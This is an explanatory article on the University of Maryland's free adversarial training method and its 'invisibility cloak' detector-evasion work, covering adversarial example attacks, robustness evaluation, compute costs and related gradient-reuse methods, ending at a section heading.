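# Free Adversarial Training and the Invisibility Cloak: Maryland's Work on Robust Vision Models

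## Adversarial examples and the two Maryland papers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a picture, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In 2019 a group around Tom Goldstein and Larry Davis at the University of Maryland released two papers, one on defence and one on attack. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, trained image classifiers that resist small alterations, and did so in about the time ordinary training takes. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, printed patterns on posters and clothes to hide people from object detectors, which are programs that locate and label things in a picture.

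### How small changes cause large errors

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made an image classifier fail by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation to its input. They found the perturbation by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. The same perturbation could mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data, so the weakness was not specific to one training run.

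Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced adversarial examples to the way networks add up their inputs. If a model multiplies each of $n$ pixel values by a weight and sums the results, an attacker can raise each pixel with a positive weight by a tiny amount $\epsilon$ and lower each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. This shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The shift grows with the number of pixels, and even a thumbnail has thousands. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its effects on different pixels tend to cancel.

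Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers keep deep networks close to linear because that makes them easier to train. An attack built on this assumption caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which leaves the digits readable. Their best-known picture, reproduced in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019), shows a panda that a classifier labels "gibbon" after an unnoticeable change.

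### What the attacker may do

Whether a model is robust depends on what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows, which researchers specify in a threat model. For image classifiers, the usual limit on changes is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel may change on the 0-to-255 brightness scale of digital images. At ε = 8, each pixel may become lighter or darker by up to about 3% of the full range.

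In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights and must either query the model and observe its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and rely on them to transfer. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transferability as the ability of adversarial examples made for one model to mislead others with different architectures and training data. Wu and colleagues use the word more broadly, also asking whether a pattern transfers from one dataset to another and from a screen to a printed object.

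A classifier's clean accuracy is the percentage of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under attack, a figure that means little without the attack and budget used to measure it.

### One step and many steps

The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Write $L(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong a network with weights $\theta$ is about an image $x$ whose true label is $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change makes the error worse. FGSM keeps only the sign of that direction and spends the whole budget at once:

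$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For a truly linear model this is the worst possible change within the budget. For a deep network it is a guess, since the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a few brightness levels further on. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, corrects for this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

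$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ clips the result so that every pixel stays within ε of its original value. PGD-K takes K such steps, usually starting from a random point within the budget.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it as it learns. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, and the MNIST error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size, which they ran as a control, left the error at 86% to 90%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form as a min-max problem:

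$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$ that gives the current network the highest loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can produce a large loss.

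Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, which can find a bad perturbation but can't prove that no worse one exists. To test how much PGD was likely to miss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, so they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist any attack that uses only gradients.

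Their main colour-image test used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained a network against PGD-7 at ε = 8 and then attacked it in several ways with the same ε.

| Attack | Network on which the attack was built | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD-7 | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
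| PGD-7 | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

An evaluator who used only FGSM would have overestimated this network's robustness by ten points compared with PGD-20, and one who used only attacks transferred from an ordinary network would have thought it almost immune.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Many rival defences had appeared stronger than this. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018 and claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on gradient masking, which meant that an attacker could not get a useful gradient from the model, although adversarial examples still existed. Some defences included a step that has no derivative, such as rounding. Some added randomness, so that a gradient computed once was wrong the next time. Others ran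 the image through so many layers of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

Athalye and colleagues found a way around each trick. When a step had no derivative, they ran the network as usual but substituted a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. When a defence used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. One defence, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a string of zeros and ones. Its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. The new attack reduced this to 30%, less than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

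The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack. The other defence whose claims survived also used adversarial training, but its accuracy was only 15%, against perturbations about half as large. Researchers in 2019 trusted the method because people who were good at breaking defences had tried to break it and failed. This did not prove that it was robust, and Athalye and colleagues had two reservations. Earlier work had found adversarial training hard to use on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and training only on perturbations with a per-pixel limit gave limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

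*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gave later evaluations a stricter common test and showed that PGD can overstate robustness. One reason is PGD's fixed step size. Another is its usual loss, whose gradient rounds to zero when a network is almost certain of the right class, which stalls the attack. In one case, dividing such a network's output scores by a constant restored the gradient and sharply lowered the measured robustness, even though the division doesn't change the network's decisions.

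Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so a poor choice of settings by the evaluator can't make a defence look stronger than it is. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search rather than gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four.

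Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-random models from recent papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten points. The Mądry model lost three points, falling to 44.04%, and the free-trained Maryland model lost 4.72, falling to 41.47%. Both losses are small compared with those of the broken defences, but the free model now trails the Mądry model, which it had appeared to match. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, and the field adopted it. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard ranked more than 120 defence models with it, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

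### What a robust model cost in 2019

The trouble with adversarial training was the amount of computation it required. To compute a gradient, a computer runs the image forward through the network and then works backward from the loss. Ordinary training does this once for each update of the weights. PGD-K does it once for each of its K steps, which must run in sequence because each starts from the result of the last. One more round then gives the gradient for the weights. Each round takes about the same amount of computation whether the gradient is for the pixels or the weights, so adversarial training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training, which is 8 times as much for PGD-7 and 31 times as much for PGD-30.

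Shafahi and colleagues report that this took about four days on a single Titan X graphics card for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. ImageNet required far more computation. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) trained against PGD-30 on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs. A standard 101-layer network took about 38 hours, and a 152-layer one took about 52 hours, or some 6,700 GPU-hours. A similar recipe in *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) took 92 hours on 64 GPUs for a 50-layer network and 94 hours on 128 GPUs for a 152-layer one.

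Shafahi and colleagues wrote that only laboratories with hundreds of GPUs could do such work. Comparing five perturbation budgets took even more computation, because each budget required training a separate model. Their method gets the perturbation's gradient from the same backward pass that updates the weights. They used it to train a robust ImageNet model in about two days on one workstation with four GPUs, although with a much smaller perturbation budget than Xie and colleagues had used.

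### The authors, their funders and two kinds of attack

*Adversarial Training for Free!* appeared at NeurIPS 2019, a major machine-learning conference. Seven of its nine authors were at Maryland: Ali Shafahi, Mahyar Najibi, Amin Ghiasi, Zheng Xu, John Dickerson, Davis and Goldstein. Christoph Studer was at Cornell and Gavin Taylor at the United States Naval Academy. Four American military and intelligence bodies funded the work: the defence research agency DARPA, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, the Office of Naval Research, and IARPA, the research agency of the intelligence services. The National Science Foundation and the chip maker Xilinx supported Studer.

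*Making an Invisibility Cloak* followed at ECCV 2020, the European computer vision conference. Only Davis and Goldstein are authors on both papers. Ser-Nam Lim worked at Facebook AI, Zuxuan Wu and Goldstein listed both Facebook AI and Maryland as their affiliations, and Facebook AI paid for part of the research. According to the project page, University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019), the final aim is a garment that makes its wearer imperceptible to detectors.

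The two papers assume very different attackers. In the free-training paper, the attacker may change every pixel of an image, but only slightly. The limit is 8 levels per pixel on CIFAR-10 and as low as 2 on ImageNet. In the cloak paper, the attacker may use any colours but controls only the area covered by a pattern, called a patch, which is roughly the size of the wearer's torso. The patch can be conspicuous because people are used to seeing boldly patterned sweaters.

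Going from small perturbations to patches changes the set $S$ in the min-max formula. A patch that turns a dark pixel light moves it by 200 levels or more, far beyond any budget that Shafahi and colleagues trained against, so a classifier's robust accuracy at ε = 8 does not show that it can resist patches.

A printed pattern can use any colour, but it has to work under harder conditions than a PGD perturbation, which is tailored to one image the attacker already has. The pattern must work on people and backgrounds its designer has never seen, through unfamiliar cameras, in changing light, and at various distances and angles. Ideally, it also works against detectors whose weights the designer does not know. A detector scores thousands of candidate boxes, or priors, in each image, and the pattern must lower the score of every one that would reveal the person.

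## How one backward pass updates both the network and the attack

PGD-7 training makes eight backward passes for each update of the weights, and seven of them update only the pixels. Shafahi and colleagues use every pass to update both the weights and the pixels. They call the method Free-m, where m is the number of times in a row the network trains on each minibatch, the small group of images it processes together.

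### Why the second gradient is cheap

A network is a chain of layers. Suppose that layer $l$ multiplies the output $h_{l-1}$ of the layer below by a weight matrix $W_l$ to get $z_l = W_l h_{l-1}$, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to get its own output $h_l$. The chain begins with the perturbed image, $h_0 = x + \delta$. Backpropagation starts from the loss $L$ and moves down, computing at each layer an error signal $g_l = \partial L / \partial z_l$. The chain rule then gives two products:

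$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_l} = g_l \, h_{l-1}^{\top} \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_{l-1}} = W_l^{\top} g_l$$

The product on the left is the gradient for the layer's weights. The one on the right passes the error down to the layer below, which needs it to compute its own weight gradient. Ordinary training stops at the bottom layer after computing $\partial L / \partial W_1$, because no weights lie further down. One more product, $W_1^{\top} g_1$, gives the gradient for the image, while a separate pass for the pixels would go through the whole network again, forward and backward. Xu and colleagues note in their review that backpropagation serves both training, which uses the derivative with respect to the weights, and attacks, which use the derivative with respect to the input.

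PGD can also save computation by skipping the weight gradient in every layer, since the attack needs only the pixel gradient. A forward pass does roughly one matrix multiplication per layer and a full backward pass does two, so this saves up to a third of the work in each attack step. *Fast AdvProp* (Mei, Han and colleagues, 2022) mentions the saving but ignores it to keep its estimates of computation simple. The usual estimate that PGD-K takes K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training is therefore somewhat high.

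One backward pass can compute both gradients only if the attacker and the trainer use the same loss. In Free-m, the trainer lowers the loss on the true label and the attacker raises it. An attacker who wants the network to predict a particular wrong class, such as "gibbon", instead lowers the loss on that class, which has different gradients. Free-m therefore trains against non-targeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class. Mei and colleagues likewise had to switch from targeted to non-targeted attacks before they could recycle gradients.

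### The algorithm step by step

Free-m starts with newly initialized weights $\theta$ and a perturbation $\delta$ of zero. The perturbation has the same shape as a minibatch, with a separate layer of pixel changes for each image position. For each minibatch, the algorithm repeats these steps m times:

1. Add $\delta$ to the images and run them forward through the network to get the loss.
2. Run one backward pass, which gives the weight gradient $g_\theta$, averaged over the minibatch, and a pixel gradient $g_{\text{adv}}$ for each image.
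3. Update the weights to reduce the loss: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \tau g_\theta$, where $\tau$ is the learning rate.
4. Update the perturbation to increase the loss: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(g_{\text{adv}})$.
5. Clip every entry of $\delta$ to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $+\epsilon$.

The algorithm then moves to the next minibatch but keeps $\delta$, so the changes it computed for one set of images become the starting point for another.

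Shafahi and colleagues repeat each minibatch, which they call minibatch replay, because a strong attack takes several updates of the perturbation and one backward pass allows only one. PGD keeps the weights fixed during these updates, whereas Free-m also updates the weights at each step.

Each weight update uses the perturbation from the previous replay, because the algorithm updates the weights before it updates the perturbation. With m = 8, the first of the eight weight updates on each minibatch uses a perturbation computed for other images, and the other seven use perturbations that have been adjusted to the current images for one to seven steps. The algorithm then moves to the next minibatch, so the last perturbation computed for these images is never used to train the network on them.

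The step in line 4 is also unusually large. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) describes each replay as taking an FGSM step of the full size $\epsilon$. Since $\delta$ starts at zero and the algorithm clips it at $\epsilon$, each entry can only be $-\epsilon$, 0 or $+\epsilon$. PGD with smaller steps can reach values in between, so it searches more finely. But with the large step, two replays are enough to move any pixel from one limit to the other, and so to undo a change that suited the previous image but not the current one.

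*Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) keeps the replay but starts from a network already trained on unaltered images and takes larger perturbation steps. It reports that both changes are particularly effective in combination with free training.

### A worked example

A classifier with two inputs is small enough to follow by hand. It computes the margin $q = y\, w \cdot (x + \delta)$, where the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and its answer is right when the margin is positive. Its loss is $\log(1 + e^{-q})$. The gradients are

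$$\nabla_w L = -s\,y\,(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad \nabla_x L = -s\,y\,w \qquad\qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{q}}$$

Both gradients contain the factor $s$, which measures how far the classifier is from being confident in the right answer. Computing $s$ takes a forward pass and the start of a backward pass, and each gradient then needs only one more multiplication.

In this example, the weights are $w = (1, -2)$, the input is $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ with label +1, the budget ε is 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The perturbation starts at zero. The margin is $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$, so the classifier is narrowly correct, and $s$ is 0.475. The weight gradient is $-0.475 \times (0.5, 0.2) = (-0.2375, -0.095)$, and the input gradient is $-0.475 \times (1, -2) = (-0.475, +0.95)$.

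The weights move against their gradient to about (1.024, −1.990). The perturbation moves along the signs of the input gradient to (−0.1, +0.1), which changes the input to (0.4, 0.3). The margin is now $1.024 \times 0.4 - 1.990 \times 0.3$, about −0.19, so the classifier gets the altered input wrong.

A second replay starts from that mistake. The factor $s$ rises to 0.547, so the weights move further than they would have before for an input of the same size. The perturbation is already at its limits and stays there.

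| | Weights | Perturbation | Margin, unaltered input | Margin, perturbed input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.00, −2.00) | (0, 0) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| After replay 1 | (1.02, −1.99) | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.114 | −0.188 |
| After replay 2 | (1.05, −1.97) | (−0.1, +0.1) | 0.128 | −0.174 |

The attacker gains far more from the first replay than the defender does. One sign step lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while the weight update restores only about 0.01 per replay. This imbalance is normal in adversarial training, because a perturbation can reach its limit in a step or two, while the network learns over many thousands of updates.

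### Counting the passes

Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of epochs, or passes over the training data, by m so that replay does not increase the total work. With 200 epochs and m = 8, the total work compares with that of PGD-7 as follows.

| | PGD-7 training | Free-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Times the network visits each minibatch | 200 | 25 |
| Backward passes per visit | 8 | 8 |
| Weight updates per visit | 1 | 8 |
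| Total weight updates per minibatch | 200 | 200 |
| Total backward passes per minibatch | 1,600 | 200 |

PGD-7 and Free-8 do the same number of backward passes each time they visit an image, so all of the saving comes from Free-8 visiting each image an eighth as often. Free-8 still makes 200 weight updates per minibatch because every backward pass also trains the network. However, it takes only 200 perturbation steps per minibatch, compared with 1,400 for PGD-7. In the experiments of Shafahi and colleagues, the Free-8 network trained on CIFAR-10 nevertheless matched the PGD-7 network under PGD attack.

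### What the shortcuts give up

Free-m departs in several ways from the min-max formula, in which the attack is complete before the network learns from it.

The attack in free adversarial training is always slightly out of date. The pixel gradient comes from the weights before the update, but the perturbation it produces is used to train the updated weights. This makes no difference in the worked example, because the best direction of attack on a linear model depends only on the signs of its weights, and one small update did not change them. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction in more complicated ways, so it matters how quickly a perturbation becomes less effective as the weights change.

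Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how well adversarial examples transfer between successive versions of a network. They saved copies of a network after three consecutive epochs of adversarial training, built adversarial examples on those copies, and tested them on the network one epoch after the last copy. They compared how often the examples fooled each network and how much loss they caused. All the ratios were above 0.93, where 1 would mean an equal effect on both networks, and all were higher than for separately trained networks. If a perturbation keeps most of its strength through a whole epoch of weight updates, a delay of one update should matter little. Zheng and colleagues suggested that this transfer might offer another explanation of why free training works. They also warned that weights change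 drastically early in training, when old perturbations tend to be useless.

Carrying over a perturbation from other images, which Shafahi and colleagues call a warm start, is a weaker part of the method, because there is no particular reason to expect a perturbation computed for a truck to work on a frog. Zheng and colleagues tested a milder mismatch by reusing each image's own perturbation from the previous epoch, after the random cropping and flipping standard in training had shifted the image. With one attack step per epoch, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 42.55%, and it rose to 50.96% when they shifted the perturbation along with the image. Clean accuracy fell from 91.65% to 85.71%, as one would expect if the misaligned perturbations had been weak attacks that let the network train on almost ordinary images.

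Free-m has the larger mismatch because it inherits a perturbation computed for a different image. It also has more chances to correct that mismatch, since it takes m full-sized steps on each visit, while that experiment allowed one. A small m leaves few steps for the correction, and at m = 1 every weight update would use a perturbation intended for other images.

Training on the same few images several times in a row can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which the network fits those images at the expense of others it saw earlier. Shafahi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which all the informative images of one class fall in the first few minibatches, leaving the network without a useful example of that class for most of the epoch.

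To measure how much replay alone hurts accuracy, they trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, only on unaltered images. They varied m and kept the total number of weight updates constant. Clean accuracy fell slightly at small values of m and sharply at large ones. Even at m = 16, it was higher than that of networks trained with PGD-7, both on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small pictures with 100 classes. The PGD-7 network reached 59.87% on CIFAR-100. They used an m of at most 10 for their free-trained networks on these datasets, so replay alone can't account for most of the clean accuracy those networks lost.

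The test measured only clean accuracy. In free training itself, raising m strengthens the attack but reduces the number of visits to each image, so it can raise or lower robust accuracy. Among the values Shafahi and colleagues tried, robust accuracy was highest at m = 8 on CIFAR-10 and m = 4 on ImageNet. It declined at higher values, where the longer attack no longer made up for the lost visits.

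### Does updating both at once help a network generalize?

Adversarially trained networks are usually much more robust on their training images than on new ones. This difference, called the generalization gap, is considerably wider than in ordinary training. Some theorists have asked whether updating the weights and the perturbation simultaneously narrows it.

Their main tool is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model changes when one training example is replaced. A model that barely changes cannot depend heavily on any single example, so it should do about as well on new data as on its training data. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) used this idea to derive generalization bounds for min-max problems in general, analyzing each training algorithm separately. Its thesis is that two players who update together may generalize better than a pair in which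 one always finishes its optimization before the other moves.

Cheng, Fu and Farnia (2024), in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training*, applied the approach to Free-m. They compared it with standard adversarial training, which fully optimizes the perturbation before each weight update, and proved bounds that suggest a smaller generalization gap for the free method. Their experiments also suggested a smaller gap for similar numbers of training iterations, though they wrote only that free training "could lead to" one.

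The result makes the method's success less surprising, but the bounds are only upper limits, so a smaller bound for one method does not guarantee that its actual generalization gap is smaller. A small gap also does not guarantee high robustness. A network with 40% robust accuracy on both its training images and new ones would have no gap, but it would be less robust on new images than a network with 90% on training images and 50% on new ones.

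### Other ways to reuse gradients and perturbations

Maryland researchers had trained a network and a perturbation together before Free-m. In 2018, six of Free-m's nine authors proposed universal adversarial training, which uses a single perturbation for every image in the dataset. Each minibatch adjusts that perturbation to raise the average loss, and in one version the same backward pass also updates the weights. Because the perturbation is meant to work on any image, it can be kept throughout training, which keeps computation low without replay. But this prepares the network for a weaker attacker, who must choose a perturbation before seeing the image. Free-m uses replay to tailor its perturbations to individual images, as PGD attacks do.

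YOPO, short for "you only propagate once", appeared in 2019 at almost the same time as Free-m. It uses the fact that the perturbation enters the network only through the first layer. After a full forward and backward pass, YOPO holds the error signal above the first layer fixed and updates the perturbation several times by recomputing that layer alone. The version called YOPO-5-3 makes five full passes per minibatch, with three of these perturbation updates after each. It collects the weight gradients from the full passes and applies them in a single update, so unlike in Free-m, the weights stay fixed while the attack is computed. YOPO's method is approximate because the error signal becomes less accurate as the perturbation changes. Using the same network and batch size on CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues found nearly identical accuracy under PGD-20, with 48.03% for free training and 47.98%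 for YOPO-5-3.

Zheng and colleagues based their method, ATTA, on the transfer they had measured between epochs. ATTA stores a perturbation for every training image and starts from it the next time the image is used, so an attack can build up over many epochs even with one step in each. On CIFAR-10, single steps accumulated over ten epochs raised the loss as much as a fresh PGD-12 attack. To keep each perturbation aligned with its image, ATTA records the random crop or flip and reverses it before storing the perturbation. It also discards all perturbations at regular intervals, every ten epochs on CIFAR-10, to clear out those from earlier versions of the network. *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) also spreads the steps of an iterative attack over consecutive epochs.

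| Method | What each perturbation belongs to | How long it lasts | Source of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-K training | One image | One visit | K separate passes |
| Universal adversarial training | The whole dataset | All of training | The training pass, in one version |
| Free-m | A position in the minibatch | Carried into the next minibatch | The training pass |
| YOPO | One image | One visit | Full passes, plus first-layer updates |
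| ATTA | One image | Several epochs | One or more separate passes |

ATTA does not recycle gradients, so each weight update takes at least two passes, but Zheng and colleagues still found it faster than free training. With one attack step, it reached 50.96% robust accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 in 134 minutes, compared with 47.68% in 640 minutes for Free-8 on the same type of GPU. They trained ATTA for 40 epochs and ran Free-m with its recommended settings, so the difference in time reflects the full training recipes, not only how each method reuses perturbations. ATTA also needs more storage. For ImageNet it must keep more than a million perturbations, while Free-m keeps one for each of the 256 images in a minibatch.

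### The same mechanism for text, graphs and ordinary accuracy

Researchers still use Free-m in its original form. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, used it to train all of its robust models. Other researchers have used the recycled gradient for different purposes.

FreeLB, a 2020 method whose authors included Goldstein, applies this idea to language models. Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so FreeLB perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. According to *DropAttack* (2021), FreeLB runs several PGD steps on the embeddings and accumulates the "free" weight gradients from each one. It updates the weights only after the last step, so the attack doesn't go out of date as it does in Free-m. K steps therefore take K times as much computation as an ordinary update. Only the weight gradients are free, in the sense that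 PGD training would have discarded most of them. FreeLB also has a different goal, which is to make language models more accurate on ordinary text.

FLAG, another 2020 method that Goldstein co-authored, does the same for graphs, which are networks of items such as papers linked by citations. It perturbs each item's numerical features, again mainly to improve accuracy on unaltered data.

Mei and colleagues had the same aim for photographs. They started from AdvProp, which improves ordinary image classifiers by training them on both unaltered and adversarial images. With its default five-step attack, AdvProp takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training. Their faster version, Fast AdvProp, turns only a fifth of the images into adversarial examples and uses one attack step. It adds random noise to these images, then computes the gradients for both the attack and the weights in a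 single pass. A second pass trains on the finished adversarial examples. To offset the extra passes, they cut training from 105 epochs to 87.

When Mei and colleagues simply reused the gradients, training became unstable. The cause was batch normalization, a common network component that rescales values using their mean and variance. During training it computes these statistics from the current minibatch, but at test time it uses running averages collected earlier. Attacks normally use the running averages too. When the shared pass used them, the loss stopped being a valid number. Mei and colleagues suspected that the network could not learn consistently from gradients computed under two different sets of statistics.

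The researchers switched the attack to minibatch statistics, which stopped the breakdown but leaked information about the correct labels, because the same images were grouped together in both the attack pass and the training pass and shared statistics. The network's training accuracy reached 88.0% on adversarial images, compared with 73.3% on unaltered ones, although adversarial images should be harder. The researchers fixed the leak by shuffling the adversarial images among the GPUs before the training pass, so that each image was grouped with different ones. Accuracy on held-out images then rose from 74.5% to 75.1%.

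Mei and colleagues also halved the weight in the loss of images used for the attack, because those images went through the network twice. They rescaled the gradients of the normalization layers too, because AdvProp keeps separate layers for unaltered and adversarial images and each set was learning from only part of the data. With both adjustments, a 50-layer network reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% without them, which was no better than after ordinary training. It also made fewer errors on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded photographs, but Mei and colleagues did not aim to make it resist deliberate attacks.

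Interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their answers, has recently used persistent perturbations too. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into thousands of simple parts. Most parts should be unnecessary for any given text, and an adversary tests this by switching off supposedly unnecessary parts in the most damaging combination it can find. To save computation, the adversary keeps its settings from one batch to the next and updates them three times on each batch. Bushnaq and colleagues place this approach in the same broad family as adversarial training with reused perturbations.

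Bushnaq and colleagues call this method efficient "but not principled", because training might trap the adversary in a spot where it no longer finds real weaknesses. For evaluation, they therefore start a new adversary on every batch and give it more steps. The new adversary moved the model's output away from the original by a moderate 0.83 on a standard measure of divergence with 20 steps, and by 25.3 with 160. They argue that complete resistance is too strict a demand in their setting, since an unrestricted adversary can exploit harmless noise.

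## In what sense the training is free

Shafahi and colleagues call their method free because it takes about as long as ordinary training. For robustness to cost nothing at all, four conditions would have to hold:

1. Each iteration, meaning one forward and backward pass and one weight update, takes no longer than in ordinary training.
2. Training needs no more iterations than before.
3. The network is as robust as one trained with PGD.
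4. Nothing else gets worse, including accuracy on unaltered images.

### Time per iteration

For CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues trained Wide ResNets at ε = 8 with the settings used by Mądry and colleagues. They compared these networks with the PGD-7 network that Mądry's group had released.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
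| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 33.20% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 40.35% | 800 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 46.19% | 785 |
| Free-10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 45.79% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 45.29% | 5,418 |

Ordinary training took 13 hours, and Free-8 took five minutes more. Both run the same number of iterations, so noticeably slower iterations would have lengthened the total. On CIFAR-100, four of the five free runs finished before the ordinary one. Computing an extra gradient can't speed up training, so differences of a few percent are probably variation in timing, and the added work is too small to detect.

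PGD-7 training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training. The expected factor from counting passes is 8, or 5.7 if the attack steps skip all the weight gradients, and the measured factor falls between the two.

The evidence for ImageNet is less direct, because the paper gives no time for ordinary training. Training a 50-layer ResNet took 3,016 minutes with Free-4, or about 50 hours on four P100 GPUs, and 10,435 minutes with PGD-2. PGD-2 should take at most three times as long as ordinary training, so by this estimate ordinary training would have taken at least 3,478 minutes. Free-4 took less than that, so there is no sign that its iterations are slower than ordinary ones. But the estimate is rough, because PGD-2 took 3.46 times as long as Free-4, which is more than the number of passes can explain.

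The abstract describes free training as 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. The lower figure matches the CIFAR-10 timings. The upper figure is based on the computation needed for PGD-30 training, which Xie and colleagues had used on ImageNet but Shafahi and colleagues did not run. Compared with PGD-2, free training was only 2.6 times faster on CIFAR-100 and 3.5 times faster on ImageNet.

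### The number of iterations

Free-m divides the number of epochs by m to keep the number of iterations constant, so its training time depends on the length of the ordinary recipe. For CIFAR-10, that recipe took 13 hours, far longer than a robust classifier needs. *Fast is better than free* later reported 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training.

The timings also leave out the search for m. The best value differed between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so someone with a new dataset might have to train several networks to choose m. PGD training needs a similar search over the number and size of its attack steps, and each trial takes longer.

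### Robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Free-8 scored 46.82% under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, about one point more than the PGD-7 network. Shafahi and colleagues trained Free-8 five times to see how much the result depended on the random starting weights. Clean accuracy was 85.95% with a spread of 0.14 points. Under PGD-20 with 20 random restarts, robust accuracy was 46.49% with a spread of 0.19 points. Free training is therefore stable from run to run. But Shafahi and colleagues had only one PGD-7 network, so they could not tell whether repeated PGD training would sometimes close the one-point gap.

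The lead was larger on CIFAR-100, where they trained the PGD networks themselves.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.84% | 0.00% | 811 |
| Free-2 | 69.20% | 15.37% | 816 |
| Free-4 | 65.28% | 20.64% | 767 |
| Free-6 | 64.87% | 23.68% | 791 |
| Free-8 | 62.13% | 25.88% | 780 |
| Free-10 | 59.27% | 25.15% | 776 |
| PGD-2 | 67.94% | 17.08% | 2,053 |
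| PGD-7 | 59.87% | 22.76% | 5,157 |

Free-6 and Free-8 were both more accurate than PGD-7 on unaltered and attacked images. Free-6 was five points more accurate on unaltered images and about one point more accurate on attacked ones. These results suggest that free training is more than a lower-compute approximation of PGD training. But the PGD networks were trained with code written for CIFAR-10, and they might have done better with settings tuned for CIFAR-100.

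### Checks for gradient masking

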